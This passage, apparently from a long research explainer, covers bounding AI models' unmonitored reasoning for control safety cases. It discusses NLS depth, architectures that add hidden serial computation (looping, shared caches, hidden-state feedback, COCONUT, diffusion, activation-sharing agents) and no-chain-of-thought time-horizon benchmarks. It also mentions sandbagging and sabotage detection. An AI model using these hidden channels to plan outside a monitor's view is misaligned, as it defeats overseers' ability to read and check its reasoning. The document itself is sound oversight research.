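- The developer has not since added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens with no human meaning or a stream of activations.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat the output as a different kind of data.
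- Training does not pass corrections backwards through the output as though it were an adjustable number. In ordinary models, choosing a definite token blocks such corrections, so no later pass can directly tune what an earlier one writes.

Sheffield and colleagues think the rule about corrections probably follows from the others, but they state it separately because they consider such training an especially likely way for outputs to lose their human meaning.

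The rule about changing the kind of data closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to translate activations into long passages of text and another to translate the text back into activations. The system would seem to have a low depth because text would appear at every step, but the text would only encode the activations. Sheffield and colleagues assign such a system a high depth.

Sheffield and colleagues also disagree with Brown-Cohen and colleagues about an existing technique, in which the model feeds a weighted blend of several candidate tokens into the next step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the blend as readable, because it is made of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's training on text did not include such blends. Under their definition, taking a thousand steps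 this way makes the model's depth a thousand times greater. Anyone who states a depth in a safety case therefore has to specify which definition they are using.

Ordinary training after the first stage doesn't change NLS depth, even if it includes reinforcement learning, training on another model's outputs, or heavy pressure to keep the reasoning short. Sheffield and colleagues chose this permissive rule because they wanted to separate today's models from more worrying designs without having to decide how much reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unreadable.

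Their circuits also differ from Brown-Cohen's. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and the model's weights are built into the gates as constants. A single gate can therefore multiply two activations by their weights, add the products and replace a negative result with zero. A circuit can have at most 10<sup>26</sup> gates. Sheffield and colleagues prefer a fixed maximum because "polynomial" size has a clear meaning only for a family of networks of growing size. They estimate that this maximum is about a million times higher than current frontier models need, but it still rules out tables of answers. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, a table covering every possible five-token prompt would need about 10<sup>27</sup> entries.

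The circuit must also behave like the actual model, apart from trivial differences such as rounding, so a developer can't claim a low depth by pointing to a shallower model with the same benchmark scores.

### The calculation for Gemma 3 1B

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ *L*(4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *d*⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. The term in *d*, the network's width, is counted four times because each layer computes several long sums in sequence, most of them over about *d* numbers. The term in *n* is for the sum that attention takes over the text, and the 17 covers everything else. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, represents each token with 1,152 numbers and accepts up to 32,768 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,152 is a little over 10, which rounds up to 11, and that of 32,768 is exactly 15. Each layer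 therefore has a depth of 4 × 11 + 15 + 17 = 76, and the whole model has a depth of 26 × 76 = 1,976.

They also counted this model's steps. In 22 of its layers, attention reads only the latest 512 tokens, and in the other four it reads the whole text. Attention in a short-range layer takes 45 steps: ten to put the token's 1,152 numbers into a form that can be compared with other tokens, nine to score those tokens for relevance, ten to add up information from the 512 tokens, ten to combine the results, and six for scaling and similar work. A feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own, takes another 28 steps, so a short-range layer takes 73 in total. A long-range layer takes 79, because summing over 32,768 tokens requires six more rounds of addition than summing over 512. Choosing the output token adds 32 steps, so the total for the model is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

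For Gemma 3 1B, the formula is only 22 steps too high because its errors nearly cancel. It treats all the layers as long-range, which adds 132 steps, but it leaves out three steps in every layer, or 78 in all, and the 32 steps for choosing the token. The errors may not cancel in another model.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model was 4,490, more than twice as high. The two counts of a single short-range layer show where the difference arises:

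| Part of the layer | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 106 | 45 |
| Feed-forward block | 63 | 28 |
| Whole layer | 169 | 73 |

In the higher count, 82 of the 169 steps are normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Sheffield and colleagues let most of the normalization run in parallel with other operations, so it adds little to the longest path. They also merge operations into single gates and pack two 16-bit activations into each 32-bit number.

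Both figures are valid upper bounds, but for different kinds of circuit. A developer could more than halve its published depth by switching to the other way of counting. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore suggests that companies report depth as a multiple of the depth of some open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), calculated the same way. "At most 1.5 times the depth of Gemma 3 27B" would mean roughly the same under either count.

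### How slowly depth has grown

Among open models, NLS depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for any given token. A model needs about 16 times as many of them to be twice as deep. Sheffield and colleagues convert this into a yearly rate using the Chinchilla scaling laws for allocating training compute, under which active parameters should grow with the square root of compute. Depth should then grow with the eighth root of compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, which implies that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year and doubles every three to four years.

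This projection applies to standard transformers and assumes that developers will keep dividing their budgets as they have in the past. Sheffield and colleagues think it may become optimal to increase depth somewhat faster. If depth grew with the fourth root of compute instead of the eighth, it would rise by about half each year.

No open model that reasons in a chain of thought has an NLS depth above 17,000. Companies don't publish the designs of their closed models, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep. Developers have also made models do more serial work by letting them write longer chains of thought, which adds to the total length of the reasoning but not to the part that nobody can read.

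### What the measure offers a safety case

A developer can work out a model's NLS depth before training begins, from the architecture, the training plan and the intended deployment. If a proposed design would break an assumption in the safety case, the developer can find out while the design is still cheap to change. A test of the finished model comes much later, when the developer has a strong incentive to find a reason to release it.

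The figure also doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, because a model can't hide layers. A low score on a test of reasoning without a chain of thought, by contrast, may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or that the model was sandbagging. Ordinary post-training doesn't affect NLS depth, so the same figure covers every fine-tuned version of a model, as long as the developer doesn't change the architecture or how the system passes information around.

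Outsiders may be able to check the figure without seeing the architecture itself, which would protect trade secrets. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report if the figure is false. OpenAI's chief scientist has already used a looser version of this measure, referring to the depth of the "computation graph" when responding to concerns about GPT-6 Astra.

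A statement of depth has to cover the whole deployed system at the longest text it will handle. If agents share activations, the path runs through all of them. Redwood Research warns that even then depth is an incomplete measure, because agents could exchange a worrying amount of information through shared activations while depth rose only slightly.

### Steps that do no thinking

The measure counts every step on the longest path equally, however trivial the computation. This gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a much higher NLS depth than similar models. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure called Sinkhorn-Knopp, which repeatedly rescales a set of numbers, with each round depending on the last. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200. Yet each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so the model can't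 be using these steps to plan anything. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

Allowing larger gates might fix this. A gate with 256-bit inputs would fit a whole run of the procedure, but it might also fit some learned parts of a network, so the definition would need further changes to avoid leaving out real computation. Sheffield and colleagues would also like a version that gives less weight to paths that involve little calculation, but they haven't worked one out. Meanwhile, they think a developer could argue for an exception by disclosing only how much calculation the steps involve and how many learned parameters they use.

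In a safety case, a figure that is too high is less dangerous than one that is too low, but it still causes problems. A developer that has won one exception will be tempted to ask for more, including some that are less clearly justified. Even the exception for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not straightforward. Leaving out the 12,200 steps shortens the longest path by only 25%, which is at most 4,250 steps, since no open chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000. This is probably because another long path doesn't go through the rescaling, and a developer asking for the exception would have to account for that path as well. Sheffield and colleagues think some of the concern is justified for Kimi-K3, an open model whose extra depth comes from a different form of attention.

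### Unreadable text that counts as readable

If a model's chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning, its NLS depth stays the same. The tokens are still natural-language-rooted, since the model first learned them from human text. A model could even do all its reasoning in a private code and have the same depth as one that writes plain English.

Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that developers can calculate before training, when nobody can know whether a chain of thought will stay legible. They considered adding legibility to the definition, but that would give developers a reason to train their models to write clean-looking reasoning, which might make that reasoning a less accurate account of what the model is doing. They weakly favour leaving it out. This seems right for a safety case, where legibility belongs to the fourth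 premise and needs its own evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a paraphrase test as one source of evidence for legibility. The tester rewords the chain of thought without changing its meaning to a person, then checks whether the model still performs as well. If it does much worse, it may have been relying on something in the original wording that people can't see. It may also be unused to the new wording, so testers first train the model a little on both versions.

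Readable text can also leave out the reasoning that produced it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly. Suppose the answer is 8 in one draft and 7 in the next. Anyone can understand both drafts, so both count as readable points, but neither includes the reasoning behind the change.

### What fits within a given depth

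The most serious limitation is that a depth of 1,954 does not measure what a model can do in 1,954 steps. Theory supports the general idea that depth limits ability. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can do only what shallow circuits of reasonable size can do. If they can write *T* intermediate steps, they can reproduce any circuit of *T* simple logic gates. But like the earlier result about planning, these results apply to inputs that grow without limit, not to the ones a particular model will receive.

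*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) addresses inputs of limited length, and its findings are less reassuring. One problem it covers is graph connectivity, or determining whether a chain of links joins two points in a network. On standard assumptions, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this for inputs of every size, but one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can. On that scaling, doubling a model's depth squares the input length it can handle, for example from 100 items to 10,000. Not every problem scales this way, and planning may not, but for those that do, a modest increase in depth can greatly increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

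The length of a chain of thought is also a poor guide to how much depth a task requires. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a kind of question that a transformer of fixed depth can answer by writing *n* tokens, and that a transformer whose depth grows with log *n* can answer without writing any. When *n* is 1,000, log *n* (base 2) is about ten. So even if today's models write a lot while working out a plan, a developer can't infer that the plan needs a lot of serial reasoning.

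A model may also use only part of the depth it has. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* examined three families of open models and found that the layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first. Current models may therefore be well below the limit set by their depth, and later models could do more with the same number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues mention training a model to do several steps of its former chain of thought inside one forward pass. The model then needs less text for the same task, but its NLS depth is unchanged.

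Ward and colleagues' trend implies roughly an eightfold increase in the no-CoT time horizon by 2030, even if developers keep to designs that reason in text. Depth, growing by a factor of 1.22 a year, would only slightly more than double over four years. A developer that stated its assumption only as a maximum depth could therefore stay within the limit while the model's opaque reasoning capacity rose past the level at which the control argument fails.

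## Architectures that raise or remove the limit

Depth has grown slowly because developers have kept building ordinary transformers. In these, the information a model carries from one token to the next re-enters the network above the layer that produced it, so the number of layers limits the length of any unwritten chain of reasoning. In other designs, the information can re-enter at the same layer or a lower one, and in most of these each new token can make the chain longer.

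### Linear attention

Ordinary attention keeps activations for every earlier token and searches them again for each new one. Mamba models, and models with DeltaNet layers, instead keep a fixed-size summary, which each layer updates as it reads a token and then feeds back into itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why this could matter. In a general recurrent network, the longest path can go up a layer or across to the next token, so its length grows with *L* + *n*, the number of layers plus the number of tokens, instead of *L* alone. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, that is 32,794 steps instead of 26.

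Mamba avoids this because its updates are linear. Suppose one token changes the summary *s* to *as* + *b*, and the next multiplies the result by *c* and adds *d*. Together they give *c*(*as* + *b*) + *d* = (*ac*)*s* + (*bc* + *d*), which is again one multiplication and one addition. A circuit can therefore merge neighbouring pairs of updates before *s* has been computed, then merge the results in the same way, so 32,768 updates take 15 rounds. Most nonlinear updates don't merge like this. Depth refers to the shallowest equivalent circuit, so it stays the same even though software usually runs Mamba one token at a time.

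DeltaNet updates can also be merged, but their *a* and *c* are matrices, so each merge takes several steps. Redwood Research estimates that DeltaNet adds somewhat more depth than Mamba and classes both increases as moderate. It also found that open models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4. The one recent exception is Kimi-K3, which has DeltaNet layers, but Redwood thinks it is probably less concerning than a transformer that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

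### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. The output of the last looped layer goes back into the first. If the model runs the whole stack *k* times, its depth is *k* times that of a single pass.

Many recent designs loop only part of the stack. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes architectures that keep separate input and output layers and repeat only the middle. If a 26-layer model ran its middle 16 layers three times, each token would pass through 58 layers, about 2.2 times the original depth, compared with 3 times if every layer were looped. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen et al., 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini loops its middle blocks three times.

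Another released model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, has 22 layers and runs all of them twice. Its developers trained it on 28 trillion tokens, so looping has moved beyond toy experiments, although three billion parameters is small by current standards. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that two passes gave the best trade-off, and that training a looped model from scratch worked much better than converting an ordinary one afterwards. If that holds generally, a developer will usually have to decide on looping before the main training run, when it can still check the decision against its safety case.

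Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, calls looping a tiny tweak. He points out that it doesn't suppress the visible chain of thought, and that a larger ordinary model would also do more of its work in activations. Both points are correct, but an ordinary model usually needs about 16 times as many active parameters to double its depth, while looping doubles it by running the same stack of layers twice, without adding parameters. Looping may therefore raise *C*, the model's opaque reasoning capacity, by a significant amount even if it takes only a tiny change to the code.

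A looped model may be no deeper than an unlooped one, since a developer could replace 120 layers with 60 layers run twice. The number of loops can also vary. Raschka describes a design in which a learned router gives harder tokens more passes. A safety case for such a model has to use the largest number of passes the deployment allows, because the average would understate the depth on the hardest tokens.

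### When loops share a cache

While generating text, a model caches activations from earlier tokens for its attention layers to read. A looped model normally needs separate cache entries for each loop. Halloran (2026) found in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* that looping effectively doubles the peak memory the model needs for attention. Developers therefore have a reason to let loops share entries, and some ways of sharing remove the limit on depth.

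Suppose the four-layer toy model, in which each layer does one round of the ten-round calculation, now runs its layers twice per token. If each loop has its own cache, the model can do eight rounds silently, so it has to write down one intermediate result. Suppose instead that the second loop overwrites the first loop's cache entries. On the first token, the third layer of the second loop reaches round seven. On the next token, the fourth layer of the first loop can read that result and do round eight, and the second loop then does rounds nine to twelve. The model finishes the calculation without writing any intermediate result, and the token in between could be any word. Every further token would add four more rounds.

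In a model with ten loops and cache entries for only five, each token adds about five loops to the chain. Over 1,000 tokens, the chain could pass through about 5,000 loops, although each token gets at most ten.

The original limit still holds if loops share entries but none reads what a later loop wrote, as when every loop reads only the first loop's entries. Developers have reasons to share entries besides saving memory. Xiong and colleagues mention a published design, the Parallel Loop Transformer, that shares them while reducing the delay looping adds to generation. A safety case therefore has to specify which loops can read which entries, as well as the number of loops.

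### Reasoning without words

COCONUT, a method from Meta, lets a model reason without writing tokens. The model feeds its final hidden state (the list of numbers in its top layer) back into the bottom layer as the next input, so each reasoning step adds a full forward pass to the unwritten chain. Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of 1,954, so 1,000 such steps would give it a depth of about 1.95 million (slightly less than 1,000 × 1,954, because the 1,954 includes 32 steps for choosing a token, which COCONUT skips while reasoning). That is about 115 times the depth of the deepest open model that reasons in text. Ordinary transformers would take around 24 years to reach that depth at a growth rate of 1.22 times a year.

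The calculation assumes that nobody can read the hidden states. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume this but leave open whether it is right, since a technique called the logit lens can translate hidden states into the tokens they most resemble. To count latent steps as readable, a developer would have to show that such translations capture what the model is using.

Two related methods multiply the limit by the same factor. One trains the model to reason in new, abstract tokens with no assigned human meaning. The other feeds back a mixture of ordinary tokens, which Redwood doesn't count as readable. Abstract tokens carry far less information than hidden states. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, one token carries at most 18 bits, while a hidden state of 1,152 16-bit numbers can hold 18,432. Redwood considers a definition that counts any sufficiently narrow channel as readable, but notes that it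 would include abstract tokens even though people might be unable to follow them. Redwood also guesses that COCONUT-like methods would start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller scale of training than abstract tokens would.

### A hidden channel beside the text

A model can also write ordinary text and carry its hidden state forward at the same time. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, built such a model at Microsoft. If *h* is the top layer's hidden state after the last token and *e* is the list of numbers that represents the token the model has just chosen, the next input is

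(*W*<sub>H</sub>*h*) ⊙ σ(*W*<sub>G</sub>*e*)

*W*<sub>H</sub> and *W*<sub>G</sub> are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore controls how strongly each part of the hidden state carries forward. The text looks normal to a monitor, but the model's next pass can continue from where the last one stopped.

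Wang and colleagues write that this adds no asymptotic serial depth during generation, while Redwood counts the design as multiplying NLS depth by the number of steps. Both can be right, because Wang and colleagues measure total serial depth and Redwood measures only the depth that can bypass the text. An ordinary transformer writing *n* tokens already has a serial chain of about *n* × *L* layers, and the design doesn't lengthen it. But the ordinary model's chain has to go through the text, and this design lets the chain bypass it, which makes nearly all of the depth opaque.

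Related designs use shorter loops. *T<sup>2</sup>MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds a state from the middle of the network into an earlier layer at the next token. If a 26-layer model carried the output of layer 20 back to layer 6, each token would add 15 layers to the chain, or about 15,000 over 1,000 tokens. Xiong and colleagues let each part of a layer read outputs from its own level and every higher level at the previous token. In their two test models, feedback from the seventh of eight blocks or the eighth of ten worked better than feedback from the final layer, probably because the final layer's state is specialized for choosing the next token.

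### How well these models work, and how deeply they think

Feedback designs improve small models. After instruction tuning, Wang and colleagues' best billion-parameter feedback model solved 73.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. A standard model trained on the same 400 billion tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens solved 70.1%. Some of the gain comes from extra computation, because the feedback model used about one and a half times as much in training as the standard model trained on 400 billion tokens. Xiong and colleagues' largest model has 4.0 billion parameters but uses only 162 million of them, excluding embeddings, for each token. Its average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for the full-bandwidth design.

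These gains are useful, and generating text with either design takes only about 1% more computation. The main drawback is the extra training. Xiong and colleagues concede that a developer with plenty of data could do about as well by using the same extra computation on a larger ordinary model. Frontier developers therefore don't yet have a compelling reason to switch, though that could change if good training data runs short.

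Some evidence also suggests that current feedback models use little of the depth they have. Training on a chain of hidden states one token at a time would be too slow, so Wang and colleagues process the whole text in parallel up to three times, with each pass reading hidden states from the previous one. This trains the model directly on chains of at most two feedback steps. They also tested whether this method could reconstruct the activations from four finished maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens. Three passes recovered the activations to within about 1.2%, and the reconstructed activations gave the same most likely next token at 99.9% of positions. If the model had relied on chains of hundreds of feedback steps, three passes should have missed much of its computation.

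This is reassuring about these models but is little evidence about future ones. The sample was only four solutions, and nobody had yet trained the model with reinforcement learning while feedback was on. Wang and colleagues sketch untested ways to do that. If long hidden chains help solve hard problems, such training would reward them. Before instruction tuning, the model already tended to write shorter reasoning with feedback on. The effect weakened after tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples came from models that had to write everything out.

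A developer can also turn the feedback off. The model then has the depth of an ordinary transformer, and its GSM8K score falls to 68.1%, about the same as the standard model's. A developer could use the fast setting for low-risk work and turn the feedback off, losing five points, where its safety case relies on a monitor. The safety case would then need to specify the setting as well as the model.

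### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model that passes only its draft from one revision to the next has the depth of a single revision, however many revisions it makes. LLaDA and Dream work this way. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, also passes a set of hidden numbers from each revision to the next without turning them into text, so its depth is the depth of one revision multiplied by the number of revisions.

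Redwood cites *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a June 2026 paper by Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which argues that researchers can often work out what these hidden numbers encode. That weakens the assumption that anything other than text is unreadable. But a control argument has to cover a model that is trying to hide something, and methods that often work could still miss what it hides. Redwood also predicts, but has not shown, that such methods will work less well as models grow.

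Redwood worries even about text-only models that rewrite thousands of words at once, because people may not be able to follow their reasoning from the drafts. One remedy it considers is to count a step as readable only if it produces a small amount of text, such as a sentence rather than 10,000 tokens.

The commercial appeal of diffusion so far is mainly speed. Song, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance claim that their own code model is significantly faster than two rivals, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion, and offers the best available trade-off between speed and quality.

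### Memories and groups of agents

The designs described so far carry hidden states through a single task. If a system can store activations in memory, its chain of opaque reasoning can continue across sessions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the number of memory writes would still bound the chain's length, but the bound would probably be too high to give any assurance. Redwood is less worried about slow loops than fast ones, and suggests that a looser definition could ignore a loop that runs only once a day or once a week. This seems risky for a safety case, because a model that improves a plan once a day for a year still makes hundreds of revisions that no one has read.

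Some models store what they learn by adjusting their own weights during a task, a technique called test-time training. Redwood counts each of these adjustments as part of the hidden chain, but not ordinary training between tasks. It is most concerned when developers also train the model to make useful adjustments, since that rewards the model for storing information for later use in a form nobody can read.

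Agents that exchange activations can do a lot of unreadable computation without a long serial chain. Suppose 100 agents each do one forward pass and send their hidden states to a coordinator, which does one more. The longest chain is only about two passes, but the system has done about 100 passes' worth of computation that no one can read. Redwood therefore proposes a second measure, the largest amount of computation that any part of a system does without going through readable text. It warns that building deeply recurrent models may take a lot of research, but that once they exist, connecting them through hidden states may be easy.

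### Per token, per output or per system

A single depth figure can hide most of these differences. The table applies several designs to Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers. The figures are rough and leave out the small amount the extra connections add.

| Design | Depth for one token | Depth over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1,954 | 1,954 |
| All layers run twice, separate caches | 3,900 | 3,900 |
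| All layers run twice, second loop overwrites the first's cache | 3,900 | 1.9 million |
| Feedback from layer 20 to layer 6 | 1,954 | 1.1 million |
| Feedback from the top layer to the bottom | 1,954 | 1.9 million |

Even if a developer truthfully reported that a model has no more than twice the depth of an ordinary one, an outsider could not tell which row of the table it belonged in. For instance, OpenAI's chief scientist remarked on the depth of its models' computation graph without specifying whether that meant the depth for one token or for a whole output.

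A control argument about a single agent needs a bound on opaque reasoning over at least the whole output, because the agent can work out a plan over that span. If the agent keeps any memory other than text, the bound has to extend across sessions. For a group of agents, the bound has to cover every channel between them, and the argument also needs a limit on their combined unread computation. A developer that can rule out all hidden memories and channels can use the per-output bound, but has to list their absence as a condition, so that adding one later voids the bound.

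## Measuring what models can do without written reasoning

A depth bound limits how long a model's unwritten chain of reasoning can be, but it shows little about how hard a problem the model can solve within that length. Evaluators can measure this directly by giving the model problems, preventing it from writing anything before its answer, and checking which ones it gets right.

Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, tested models on competition mathematics without written reasoning and compared their success with the time people need for the same problems. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning that without writing any working it solved about half of the problems that take a person that long. The horizon had been doubling about every nine months across model generations.

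A safety case has to bound a model's capacity for opaque reasoning across plans of every kind, and mathematics tests only a narrow part of it. In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Ward and colleagues, including Greenblatt, extended the approach to many other subjects.

### From right answers to minutes

The tester first has to stop the model from reasoning in text, including in code comments, where a model can reason while writing a program. Questions with one-token answers are the cleanest test because they leave no room for written reasoning. Multiple-choice scores also need to be corrected for guessing. With four options, a model that guesses averages 25%, and the usual correction turns a raw score of 64% into 52%.

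The scale of difficulty comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long a skilled person takes over each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on quick tasks to near 0% on long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the horizon and *p* the model's chance of success, the curve is

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The left side is the odds of success, and *k* sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. The tester picks the *h* and *k* that best fit the model's record of right and wrong answers.

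*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, describes this curve as a convenient form, not an account of how reasoning degrades. The study also tried exponential decay, in which each extra minute a problem takes a human multiplies the model's chance of success by the same factor. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

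The curves can differ widely away from the 50% point. The table shows both for a model with a three-minute horizon, with *k* = 1 for simplicity.

| Human time for the task | Success on the logistic curve | Success with exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 80% | 84% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 minutes | 25% | 13% |
| 27 minutes | 10% | 0.2% |
| 5 hours | 1% | practically zero |

With exponential decay, success falls to 1% at about 20 minutes instead of five hours. A safety case should state *C*, the model's opaque reasoning capacity, at a success rate much lower than 50%. Estimates of that figure from a published 50% horizon differ by a factor of 15 depending on the curve, so a developer would do better to test the model on long tasks directly.

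### Fourteen models, 43 benchmarks

Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Their 43 benchmarks contain more than 30,000 questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects such as scheming. Some questions require a one-token answer, some a longer output, and others actions over several turns. The main estimate uses the short-answer benchmarks (32 for GPT-5.5).

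Human time here means the average time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. The researchers used recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest after showing it examples of human times. To measure uncertainty, they repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times on random samples of the benchmarks, questions and models' attempts, and also varied the human times.

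GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, which Ward and colleagues treat as a lower bound. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even at the slow end of the interval, it would be almost ten minutes by 2030. The width of the interval matters for planning because, from 2028 to 2030, the horizon would double at the slow end, roughly quadruple at the central rate, and grow about twentyfold at the fast end.

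The central growth rate stays roughly the same when the researchers drop any single model or add the questions with longer output. The doubling time for individual subjects ranges from 246 to 387 days, which includes Greenblatt's figure of nine months (about 274 days).

The level is much less certain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a follow-up that uses the same questions, gives a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5. The problems that the model solves half the time could therefore be anywhere from about a minute to about an hour long. The follow-up also lists GPT-5.5's raw score on each benchmark, and a selection of these scores shows why the interval is so wide.

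| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's score without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM1K) | 84% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% |
| Greenblatt's competition maths | 39% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% |
| Sudoku | 25% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle like sudoku, with sums) | 3% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% |

GPT-5.5 fails on some puzzles that take people little time and passes on others that take them much longer, whereas a model with one underlying ability would fail only on the slower tasks. GPT-5.5's time horizon is therefore an average over a particular mix of questions, and it changes a lot when a random sample includes more science and less sudoku.

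In an online discussion of the study, one reader pointed out that only one of the short-answer tasks takes people more than half an hour. In that task, from SHADE-Arena, the model has to spot sabotage in the records of another agent's work. From the agent's actions alone, GPT-5.5 caught 56% of the sabotage at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1.5% of the innocent records. Another reader noticed that, with only this task at the long end of the scale, models seem to do better on one-hour tasks than on five-minute ones, which a curve that only falls as tasks get longer cannot represent.

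The researchers replied that their full suite has more long tasks, that including them changes the trend little, and that leaving out any one benchmark doesn't alter their conclusions. That seems a good defence of the growth rate, but it is a weaker defence of using the horizon as a guide to long reasoning, because nearly all the short-answer evidence on tasks longer than half an hour comes from a single unusual task. This shortage became acute with GPT-6 Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks.

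### Difficulty in another model's tokens

Because many of the human times are estimates, Ward and colleagues also scored each question by how much another model has to write to answer it. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, tried every question eight times, and the score is the number of reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, or roughly a thousand words. The horizon has doubled every 437 days across successive models (95% interval 341 to 571), and extrapolating the trend gives about 3,700 tokens by 2028 and 12,000 by 2030.

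The token scores don't use human times, so the similar growth rate supports the trend. The narrower interval overstates the precision of the estimate because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the token scores.

The scores also have weaknesses. Using the shortest successful attempt favors lucky guesses. If o3-mini picked at random among four options, it would get at least one of its eight attempts right about 90% of the time. The researchers also dropped every question that o3-mini never solved. Other models rarely solve those questions without a chain of thought, so dropping them removes mostly failures and probably makes the token horizon a little too long.

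o3-mini may spend many of its tokens checking an answer or pursuing an approach it later abandons, and GPT-5.5 may reach the answer by a shorter route. The 1,500 tokens therefore shouldn't be read as 1,500 forward passes of serial work done in one.

### Why the horizon grows faster than depth

The no-CoT horizon doubles about every year, while Sheffield and colleagues project that depth in ordinary transformers doubles only every three to four years. The trend implies that the horizon grew about eightfold over the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Depth growing at the projected rate would account for a factor of 1.8, and open models have hardly become deeper in that time. Most of the increase must therefore have come from models making better use of the layers they had.

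A model can do more unwritten reasoning if it completes each step early enough to use the result in the next. To answer where a film's director was born, for example, the model has to identify the director before it can retrieve the birthplace. If it identifies the director only in a late layer, it has already passed the layers that retrieve birthplaces, and it can fail even though it knows both facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied activations from a late layer back into an earlier one. The model then correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had got wrong, which supports this explanation. Training the model to identify the director sooner could have a similar effect without adding a layer.

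A model can also learn to skip steps. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked solutions and gradually removed the written steps during training until none were left. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), this approach still gave more than 50% accuracy on GSM8K. This training doesn't change the model's depth.

Larger models can store more facts and partial results, and work on more of them at once. Most of the added parameters have gone into width, which doesn't raise the maximum number of sequential steps a network can do but can reduce the number a problem needs.

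These gains can't continue forever at a fixed depth, but nobody knows how near the limit is. In several open models, the later layers contribute much less than the earlier ones, which suggests that there is still room for more gains.

Written reasoning has improved even faster. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with METR's original trend for software tasks, where models could use a chain of thought and the time horizon doubled every 182 days. The two horizons grew at a similar rate until GPT-4. Since then, most of the progress has come from reasoning in text, so models do a growing share of their hardest work where a monitor can read it. This doesn't widen the margin in a control argument, because the argument compares *C* with *R*, the least serial reasoning that any harmful plan requires, and *R* doesn't rise when models get better at reasoning in writing. A *C* that doubles every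 year uses up the margin at the same speed, however fast written reasoning improves.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning can still benefit from extra text, such as a hundred dots printed before its answer or five copies of the question instead of one. Each added token gives it another forward pass in which to work on the problem. Researchers call dots, counting sequences and other meaningless text *filler tokens*.

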